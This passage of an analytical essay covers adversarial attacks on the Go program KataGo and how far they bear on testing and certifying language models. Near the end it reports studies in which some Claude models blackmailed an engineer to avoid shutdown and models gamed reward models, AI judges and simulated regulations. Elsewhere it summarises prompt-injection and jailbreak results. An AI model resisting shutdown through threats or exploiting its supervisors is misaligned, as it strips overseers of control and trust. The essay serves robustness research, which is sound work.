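Average strength is the easiest to establish. Ratings are enough if the opponents are varied enough and some of them link the scale to human players. Opponents that don't share the program's blind spots are especially valuable. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) uses such an opponent in the endgame, measuring how often KataGo can win against an exact solver, a program that calculates perfect play. A solver can't make a network's mistakes about which groups are alive. But it can only handle positions simple enough to solve, so it can't test the long middle game in which the loop attack takes shape.

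To show that failures are rare in normal use, a developer first has to define failure. "Losing a group that an amateur would have saved" is a better definition than losing a game, since one side loses every game. Someone then has to find those cases without relying on evaluations by KataGo or a similar program. The 2021 error was found only because a person wondered about a resignation.

The sample also has to be large. To support the claim that it fails in fewer than one game in a million, a single network must play about three million games without a failure. That is roughly 700 times the number of rating games the average KataGo network has played.

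Test positions can help assess rare situations. The contributor who recommended the term "misevaluation" also discussed results on a forum user's set of basic loop positions. In one subset, all the looped groups should live and KataGo's estimated chances should have been above 90%, but they were "still all over the place". During the repair, many estimates dipped because the network had over-learned that looped groups die. On a test set containing only doomed loops, this would have looked like progress. Even a good set shows only how the program judges the positions in it. To estimate a failure rate, the developer also needs to know how often such positions arise.

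Normal use can also change. In the same thread, a user reported that people seemed to be using the loop strategy on another Go server. Once an exploit is public, some ordinary users will try it, so a failure rate measured beforehand no longer applies to the opponents the program now faces.

### Testing whether a program can be cheaply made to fail

Tseng and colleagues' definition of training-compute robustness is a good starting point for this claim. It measures the least computing power an attacker needs to train a winning adversary. To turn it into a test, a developer has to fix several conditions in advance.

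The first is the attacker's access. An attacker with white-box access can read the program's weights, so it could copy the program and win half the games against it without any training. Those wins would not reveal a flaw, so the certificate should require a win rate well above half, restrict access, or both. The Go researchers used gray-box access, which withholds the weights. Black-box access is narrower still and shows the attacker only the program's moves.

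A developer testing its own program can use more access than it expects an attacker to have, which gives the result a margin of safety. For example, Wang and colleagues propose a search in which the adversary fine-tunes a copy of the victim's network to predict the victim's moves against it. This copy might predict the moves of a victim that uses search better than the victim's raw policy does, with much less computation than running the victim's full search. The method needs the victim's weights, which their threat model doesn't give the attacker, but a developer has them and could use it.

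The certificate also has to define the set of opponents, because no practical program could be human-robust against every conceivable one. Tseng and colleagues give the example of a nearly unbeatable opponent that resigns as soon as it detects that a human has taken over from the program. The human would always do better than the program against this opponent. For Go, they suggest limiting the claim to opponents that an attacker can train with a reasonable amount of computing and gray-box access.

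The computing needed to develop an attack depends heavily on where the attacker starts. The big adversary, which beats the May 2024 network, took 3,671 GPU-days to train in total, but only 293 of those went into training it from an earlier adversary. Both figures belong in a report, because the larger one estimates the computing needed to start from nothing and the smaller one the computing needed by someone who has the earlier adversary. Neither describes what it takes to use an attack once people understand it. Pelrine needed no computing during his games, though he did need skill and an attack that others had used a lot of computing to find.

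Another useful comparison is between the attack and simply training a stronger player. Tseng and colleagues matched the 2022 network against victim 9, the final network from their nine rounds of adversarial training, with both using 4,096 visits. The 2022 network won 66% of the games by playing better Go, and it had taken 77% as much computing to train as victim 9. Adversary 9 won 59% at the same setting, with 26% as much training computing as victim 9. If the known way to beat a program with the least computing is to train another of similar strength, the tests have found no easy exploit. The less computing an attack needs compared with training such a program, the more serious the flaw.

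Every repair needs to be tested against new attacks, not just the old one. After KataGo's first repair, the original adversary lost all 400 of its games at 1,600 visits. By the rule of three, this is strong evidence that its true win rate at that setting is below 0.75%. But the bound does not apply to a changed adversary, and further training produced one that won nearly half its games even at 4,096 visits.

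A new network design can also resist an old attack and still be vulnerable to new ones. The adversary fine-tuned against the May 2023 network won only 51 of 400 games (12.75%) against a KataGo network of a newer design, but adversaries trained specifically against later networks of that design beat those networks most of the time. The low win rate of the old attack therefore did not show that the new design was safer. Old attacks are still worth running after each change, because they can reveal that an earlier repair has stopped working.

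Tests should also cover the range of search settings that people will use. A program that resists an attack when it searches a lot can still lose to it on a slower computer, where it searches less. The atari adversary won 81% of games against victim 9 at 512 visits but 4% at 4,096, so a certificate based only on the higher setting would have missed it. More search may not always help, either. One question in *Analysing KataGo* is whether deeper search ever leads to worse moves than a small search.

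Tseng and colleagues noticed that some adversaries won far more often in training than in evaluation, partly because KataGo's training code turns off a method of choosing moves that the program uses by default in normal play. The adversaries were therefore learning to beat a weaker version of the program. The test should use the configuration that users will run, or the attack may fail for reasons that have little to do with the program's robustness.

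With these conditions in place, the main figure to report is the amount of computing needed to break the program. For the May 2024 network, the entry might read: "At 4,096 visits, an attacker with gray-box access can win 75% of games after at most 3,671 GPU-days of training, or 293 if starting from an existing adversary." The words "at most" are needed because someone may later find a method that takes less computing. Such an entry is more informative than "passed" or "failed", and it lets a buyer compare the computing an attack requires with what an attacker would gain.

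### What a failed attack is worth

A successful attack shows that a program can be exploited under the conditions tested, but an attack may fail either because the program is robust or because the attack was poor. Tseng and colleagues' definition uses the minimum resources needed across all possible training methods, whereas a failed attack shows only that the method tried did not work with the resources used.

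About 700 GPU-days into training the gift adversary, the researchers raised the victim's search from 128 visits to 256. The adversary's win rate collapsed and it stopped learning well, but it recovered when they returned to 128. The finished adversary won 91% of its games against the victim at 512 visits. A tester whose budget had run out during the collapse might have reported that the program could resist attack at 256 visits.

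The strength of the adversary's search can make a similar difference. An early version of the loop adversary struggled when KataGo used more search if it predicted KataGo's replies from the policy network alone. It won all its test games when it ran KataGo's full search to predict them. Both tests used the same victim and the same adversary network.

The nine rounds of adversarial training show most clearly that a program can withstand some attacks and still be vulnerable to others. Adversary 9 beat the victims against which adversaries 5, 6 and 8 had stalled, even at 4,096 visits. Without adversary 9, the earlier results would have suggested that the defence was starting to work. Victim 9 also lost most of its games to adversary 9 at that setting, although it looked secure against the atari and stall adversaries. Tseng and colleagues therefore say that they "cannot conclude" from the atari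 adversary's failure that victim 9 is invulnerable at high levels of search.

A simple calculation shows how much a failure should change someone's mind. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a cheap attack exists, and that the method will find it with probability *s* if it does. After one failed attempt, the chance that a cheap attack exists is

$$\frac{0.5\,(1-s)}{0.5\,(1-s)+0.5} = \frac{1-s}{2-s}$$

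Three of the nine adversaries stalled against victims that turned out to be beatable, so two thirds is a rough guess for *s*. With that value, a failed attempt lowers the chance that a victim is beatable from 50% to 25%. If *s* were 95%, the chance would fall to about 5%. A second independent failure would lower it further, but attacks that use the same algorithm and related starting points may fail for the same reason.

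This suggests that when an attack finds no flaw in a new version, testers should run the same attack, with the same budget, against a version with a known flaw, such as the 2022 network. The failure against the new version means little if the attack also misses the known flaw. It is stronger evidence if the attack finds that flaw, though the new version's flaws may be harder to find.

Whether failures can ever provide strong assurance depends partly on how many kinds of flaw exist. Every attack known when *Potential rank inflation on OGS* began belonged to a category that people could easily describe, such as passing too early or misjudging loops. An early contributor thought that KataGo might learn these categories one by one until no obvious flaws were left, whereas image classifiers remain vulnerable to slight variations of the same noise. The gift attack fits this view, since it was easy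 to describe and adding examples stopped it. The loops don't fit, because humans see them as one category but KataGo kept losing to new variations after it had learned the old ones. A tester therefore has to look for new variations even within the categories a program has learned to handle.

### Testing evidence in a safety case

Engineers in fields such as railways, aviation and nuclear power have long had to decide how much testing can prove. They often present the answer in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. The argument divides this claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. Test results support a claim only as far as the test conditions match those in the claim. Reliability engineers call the expected mix of conditions the operational profile. If that profile or the system changes, engineers have to justify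 relying on the earlier results.

Testing also has limits when there is no opponent. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued in 1993 that testing alone cannot establish the extremely low failure rates expected of some critical software. A common target in aviation is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this would take three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years on a single machine. Developers therefore need other evidence, such as evidence about the design or a mathematical proof.

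Even an unlimited number of games against ordinary opponents would show only how well KataGo plays against such opponents. A safety case for KataGo would need a separate argument about deliberate attack, with its own assumptions about the attacker. Proposed safety cases for advanced AI face a similar problem when they rely on a system being unable to do something dangerous, because the evidence for that is only as good as the testers' efforts to make the system do it.

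Different parts of the assurance case could rest on different kinds of evidence. For the claim that KataGo won't pass too early, the patch that removes passing from its options is much better evidence than a long run of games, because anyone can inspect the rule. But the patch created a new weakness in standoffs where passing was the right move, so a developer who added it would have to re-examine the rest of the case. There is no comparable rule for the claim that KataGo will defend its loops, so that part of the case would depend almost entirely on failed attacks.

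People who write safety cases also keep track of defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a step in the argument. Wu's observation from 2020 or 2021 that KataGo and its relatives misjudge large loops would have been one. In the part of the case about normal use, it would have been fair to reply that such positions almost never occur, but the doubt about deliberate attack would have remained until someone tried to force a loop.

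Keeping such a case up to date would take a lot of compute. KataGo's website lists 944 networks. The attack on the May 2024 network used comparatively little compute, 293 GPU-days, but a new attack of that size on every network would take about 277,000 GPU-days, more than six times the estimated compute used to train the May 2024 network. In practice, developers would have to choose which versions to certify and tell users that the certificate does not cover the others.

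## Whether the lesson reaches beyond Go

Few people need a Go program that can withstand a hostile opponent, so these results matter more widely only if other AI systems have similar weaknesses. Tseng and colleagues argue that robust systems will probably be harder to build in other domains, because Go favours the defender. The programs are far stronger than any human, and an attacker can only make legal moves. Since one player's gain is the other's loss, playing well should not conflict with resisting attack. Three defences failed despite these advantages and a clear target, an attack simple enough to explain to novices.

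The argument works only if these conditions really help the defender and other systems lack them.

### How favourable is Go?

KataGo's margin over human players is the weakest part of the argument. The margin would help protect a program if skill in ordinary games carried over to unusual ones, but KataGo's skill did not carry over to loops of stones. This is strong evidence that superhuman strength is not enough for robustness. It also makes Go look less special, because a system without KataGo's margin may not be missing much protection.

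The rules of Go limit the legal moves on each turn but still leave an attacker a very large number of possible sequences. The attacker chooses from at most 361 points, plus a pass, on every turn. With 200 options on each of 100 turns, there are about 10^230 possible sequences. By comparison, one common attack on language models adds ten tokens, or word fragments, to a prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 ways to do this, though attackers can write much longer prompts. These counts don't measure how hard it is to find a successful attack.

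Go does have the advantage that its rules define failure, so the defender always knows who won and can train on the result. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, point out that a chatbot can produce an effectively unlimited range of undesirable outputs, which makes it hard to say when an attack has succeeded. They therefore studied models that score texts, where ranking an irrelevant passage above a relevant one is clearly an error.

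Strength and robustness don't conflict in perfect play, but a real network has limited capacity, so improving one may weaken the other. Tseng and colleagues' network lost a little ordinary strength over nine rounds of attack and defence, though KataGo's official repair, which used far fewer attack positions, caused no such loss.

Training other systems to resist attacks doesn't always severely reduce their ability either. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind trained its Gemini models to ignore malicious instructions hidden in material such as emails, with no noticeable loss of ability on other tasks. The search models that Tamber and colleagues trained against attacks even became slightly better at their ordinary work, though their reward models, which score a language model's answers, did not clearly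 improve.

Go is a somewhat favourable case for behavioural assurance, mainly because failures are easy to recognise. That is not enough to predict how other systems will behave, so testing those systems matters more than comparing them with Go.

### Frozen victims and unlimited queries

The victim Go programs never changed, and the adversaries could query them without limit. A commenter on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* thought this was very different from how a player prepares for a human opponent. It also differs from attacking an online service whose operator can limit queries, block accounts or retrain the model. The original loop adversary played about a million training games, so a vigilant operator might have stopped it long before it learned to win.

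This objection has less force where attacks need fewer queries. Shi and colleagues' most successful reported attack on Gemini 2.5 took 2,160 queries to develop. They could develop a highly effective attack on the earlier Gemini 2.0 Flash, with no defences in place, for less than $10. Many language models also stay fixed for some time after release, and anyone can download an open-weight model and query it without being noticed.

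### Larger and broader models

KataGo's 2022 network had about 47 million parameters and was trained only on Go. Leading language models are much larger and are trained on text about almost every subject, so they might have fewer blind spots.

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues tested whether larger language models are harder to attack. Two of them, Tom Tseng and Adam Gleave, had also worked on the Go attacks. The models ranged from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters, and most of the tasks were classification tasks such as detecting spam. Before any safety training, the effect of size depended on the task. When the models judged film reviews, one attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against a model with 12 billion parameters. When they detected spam, one model was easier to attack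 than another less than one-fiftieth its size. On a task comparing the lengths of words, size made no apparent difference.

Later work has not settled the question. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) also finds that size alone does not consistently improve robustness, while more computing power reliably helps the attacker. Davies reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that general capability correlates only weakly with resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Capability accounts for about 10% of the variation in resistance.

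*Bigger Is Safer* (2026), by contrast, found that models with greater capacity generally withstood more tampering with the prompt. It tested 21 models that learned a task from examples in the prompt. But models that scored below 70% without any attack showed almost no robustness, so part of the trend may only reflect whether a model could do the task at all. The trend also had exceptions, including one comparison in which a model with 3 billion parameters did slightly better than one with 7 billion.

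Adversarial training worked better on Howe and colleagues' classifiers than it did in Go. Each round added 200 new attacks, optimised against the current model, to a pool of examples. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. After nine rounds in Go, a newly trained adversary still won most of its games against the final network.

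Part of this difference may come from how hard the attacker tried. Howe and colleagues found that success rates rose steadily as the attacker used more computing, even against models that had been through adversarial training. At every model size they studied, the attacker gained if both sides doubled their computing. This advantage shrank as models grew, and if that trend continues, attacking a large enough model will take more computing than defending it. Nobody has found a similar trend in KataGo, but there are no published attacks on its newest and largest networks.

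The closest parallel to KataGo's repair is an experiment in which Howe and colleagues trained language models to resist hostile text at the end of a prompt, then moved the text elsewhere. When it came nine tenths of the way through, larger models kept most of their protection, while smaller ones lost much of theirs. When it came at the beginning, no model of any size resisted it reliably. KataGo similarly learned to defend loops in the corner and then lost to loops on the side. Larger language models did generalise further, which is a reason for some optimism, but only to attacks close to the ones in training.

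Language models can use more computation for each answer, much as KataGo can search more positions before each move. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) let two OpenAI models reason for longer before answering. The success rate of many attacks fell towards zero without any adversarial training, although there were important exceptions. Extra search helped KataGo much less against the original loop attack.

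Wu and Xiang (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that more reasoning also made smaller open models more robust, but that it made them less robust when the attacker could read their intermediate reasoning.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra computing helps more when an attack resembles the training data, and so helps most for models that are already fairly robust. The Go results partly fit this explanation. The 2022 network had trained on very few vulnerable loops and gained little from extra search. Victim 9, the last network from the nine rounds, had trained on many and overcame one new loop adversary with extra search. But extra search did not enable it to overcome adversary 9, so practice with loops in general was not enough.

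### Are Go programs unusually fragile?

The problem could also lie in how Go programs learn. KataGo follows AlphaZero's method, and the evidence so far suggests that self-play supplies too few examples of some positions.

Smaller games allow a more exact check of the method, because a solver can calculate the best move in any position. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, trained AlphaZero-style programs on Connect Four and on Chomp. In Chomp, players take turns choosing a square on a grid and removing it along with everything below and to the right, and whoever takes the poisoned corner loses. The researchers also trained versions that learned from the solver's best moves as well as from self-play. The table covers 60 games for each program:

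| Game | Training | Moves that matched the solver | Games with no mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | Self-play | 79% | 0 |
| Connect Four | Self-play and solver | 85% | 0 |
| Chomp, 9×10 board | Self-play | 61% | 0 |
| Chomp, 9×10 board | Self-play and solver | 95% | 34 |
| Chomp, 10×11 board | Self-play | 47% | 0 |
| Chomp, 10×11 board | Self-play and solver | 100% | 60 |

On these Chomp boards, the programs trained only by self-play made their first mistake on the opening move. They had played perfectly on square boards, where the first player has a simple winning strategy based on symmetry. In Connect Four, the solver ranks faster wins above slower ones, so a move that differs from the solver's is not necessarily a blunder. But in a sample game the position kept changing between won, drawn and lost, so at least some of the mistakes were serious.

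The solver-trained program made no mistakes in its 60 games on the 10×11 board, but it chose a wrong move in 6 of 35 positions reached by random play. This resembles KataGo's difficulty with positions that its own games rarely reach. However, the sample is small, and the 9×10 board showed the reverse, with mistakes in the games but none in the sampled positions.

These experiments support the idea that AlphaZero's method can leave large gaps in a program's play. They don't show how easily an opponent could exploit those gaps, because the programs never faced an adversary. Play improved with the solver's help, which suggests that self-play was part of the problem. Full-sized Go has no such solver, which limits how far KataGo's developers could use this remedy.

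*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested whether training against more varied opponents makes players harder to exploit in another two-player game. It used two population methods, PSRO and a league of opponents. Most of the players were harder to exploit than one trained without an opponent. However, an adversary trained against each of the resulting players eventually won more than half the time. This suggests that self-play alone does not explain the weakness, and makes it less likely that Go programs are a special case.

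Language models learn very differently from Go programs, but they too can resist old attacks while remaining vulnerable to new ones. Shi and colleagues ran attacks developed against Gemini 2.0 on its successor, Gemini 2.5, which had been trained on examples of malicious instructions. The success rate fell from 92% to 18%. They then developed new attacks against Gemini 2.5, and one succeeded 94.6% of the time in a scenario involving calendar events. The researchers say they would have overestimated the model's robustness without the new attacks. The training still reduced success rates across their three attack methods by about 47% on average.

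Such failures are common enough that *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists robustness to attack as unsolved and says that testers regularly miss failures before release. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute describes jailbreaks that worked across many kinds of harmful request in every system the institute tested. More encouragingly, for requests about biological misuse, experts took 40 times as long to find such a jailbreak in one model as in another released six months earlier. KataGo's repairs produced no comparable increase in the computing an attack required.

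A Go program is also fragile because it has usually lost the game once it loses a large group, and nobody can step in to undo the mistake. Other AI systems can have several layers of protection. In the calendar scenario, Shi and colleagues added a warning to Gemini 2.5's instructions not to reveal private information, and the success rate of the best attack fell to 6.2%. With the same warning, the rate on the older model was 10.8%, so the newer model and the warning together worked better than either alone. The Go experiments tested a program by itself, and a wider system may be safe enough even if one part of it is exploitable.

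Extra layers help less if they have the same weaknesses. A second Go program checking KataGo's moves might miss a doomed loop, since Leela Zero and ELF also misjudged loops.

### When the attacker is another AI system

Vulnerable loops are so rare in ordinary games that most people can reasonably keep using KataGo to study Go. But rarity offers little protection when somebody gains from causing the failure, and in other settings an ordinary user can meet an attack without doing anything unusual. For example, when someone asks an AI assistant to summarise their email, one of the messages may come from an attacker, who can tailor it to the model's weaknesses.

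A more basic objection is that the loop attack needs an opponent who is trying to make KataGo fail. Many people who worry about advanced AI are more concerned that a system might do harm unprompted, perhaps by pursuing aims its developers never intended. The Go results don't provide direct evidence about this, because KataGo was playing to win throughout and misjudged the position.

However, the opponent can be a training process rather than a person. FAR AI's essay *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) points out that many plans for making AI safe use one AI system to train or check another. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, a reward model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and a language model is then trained to score highly on it. If the reward model gives some bad answers high scores, training will push the language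 model towards them. Training then exploits the reward model's errors much as the adversary exploited the Go program's, even if no one intends it.

The essay rates the risk as high for this method and for others that reward a system for satisfying an AI supervisor. It rates the risk as low to medium when a system is only trained to imitate examples, because the system then gains little by misleading its supervisor. So the Go results don't apply equally to every training method.

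This setting also removes much of the objection about frozen victims. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), a language model trained on mathematics problems with another model's verdict as its only reward. Each run produced 76,800 answers for this judge to mark, not far short of the 92,000 games that the passing adversary played in training. As a check, the researchers built a judge that accepted any answer not set in the usual box. A model primed to give unboxed answers was exploiting this flaw by step 150, after the judge had accepted about 300 of them. Without the priming, a model produced only five unboxed answers in an entire run and never learned to exploit the flaw. A flaw can therefore go unexploited for a while if training doesn't happen to find it, as KataGo's weakness did until an adversary began winning with loops.

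A better supervisor can slow this down. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) finds that, within one family of models, weaker judges were exploited sooner. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained with judges that did not reason before scoring learned to exploit them severely. Models trained with reasoning judges also earned nearly the highest possible scores, but a larger judge not used in training rated their answers increasingly well too. The answers may have improved, or both judges may have had the same weakness. Matches between Go programs that share a blind spot are ambiguous in the same way.

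Tamber and colleagues tried to make the supervisor more robust. They combined several kinds of adversarial training for reward models, then used those models to train language models. An independent AI judge preferred the results to those from an ordinary reward model, but only by about 46% to 43%, with the rest tied. The language models also drifted less from their starting point, which is consistent with less exploitation of the reward model.

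The protection had gaps like those in KataGo's repair. Combined training cut the success rate of one attack on a reward model from 95% to 65%. But an attack that replaced words with plausible alternatives, which was not among the training methods, still succeeded 97% of the time, down from 99%, although it needed more changes to the text. Defences against altered words often gave little protection against inserted sentences, and vice versa. Combining methods gave the broadest protection, which suggests that KataGo might also benefit from training against more varied attacks.

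*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) describes an even closer parallel to the repeated Go repairs. Language models searched for loopholes in simulated regulations, and each loophole was closed once a model had exploited it. With realistic regulations, the models kept adapting and finding new loopholes. They did this less with artificial rules containing loopholes planted by the researchers, so a test with a few known flaws may underestimate how long such a search can continue.

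Training with an imperfect supervisor can still be useful despite these results. Developers can penalise a model for moving too far from its starting point, and they can collect new human judgements when it begins exploiting the reward model. They may then need only extra human feedback to correct the exploitation. But new judgements help only if people can recognise bad answers. That would be hardest on very complex tasks, where developers also have most reason to rely on an AI supervisor.

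### Training on the test and training more broadly

Anthropic has studied harmful behaviour that arises without an attacker. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines fictional scenarios in which the company's Claude models face an ethical dilemma while pursuing a goal. Some models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers asked which kinds of training would prevent such behaviour in these scenarios and elsewhere.

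They began by training on scenarios similar to the test, much as David Wu had begun with loop positions from the adversary's games. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 30 million tokens of examples in which the model behaved well reduced its misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. Examples that also explained the reasons for behaving well reduced it to about 3%, and 85 million tokens of them reduced it to about 1%. But training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a later model trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, yet it misbehaved far more often than its successors in situations unlike its training.

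Training on known cases therefore gave a misleading impression of how much had changed elsewhere, as it had with KataGo.

The researchers then tried examples in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave advice, unlike the test, where the model itself had to act. Three million tokens of advice improved the test result as much as 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and the model also did better in the audits. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Misbehaviour stayed at 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles for its behaviour. Documents about those principles, together with stories about AI systems behaving well, also helped, reducing the blackmail rate in one experiment from 65% to 19%.

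None of KataGo's repairs carried over this well. One possible reason is that a language model already has many relevant concepts from earlier training, so an explanation can connect cases that look different. A person can tell a novice why a loop is in danger, but KataGo learns only from positions and results, so nobody can explain this to it in words.

Unlike the Go tests, Anthropic's scenarios and audits did not include an attacker trained against the improved models, although they covered a wider range of situations than the training examples. Kutasov and colleagues say they cannot rule out situations in which Claude would still take harmful action. The repaired KataGo networks also looked much safer until researchers trained new adversaries against them. For a closer comparison, researchers could train an attacker against a model that had learned from the advice examples, then measure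 how much computation the attacker needed to restore the old behaviour.
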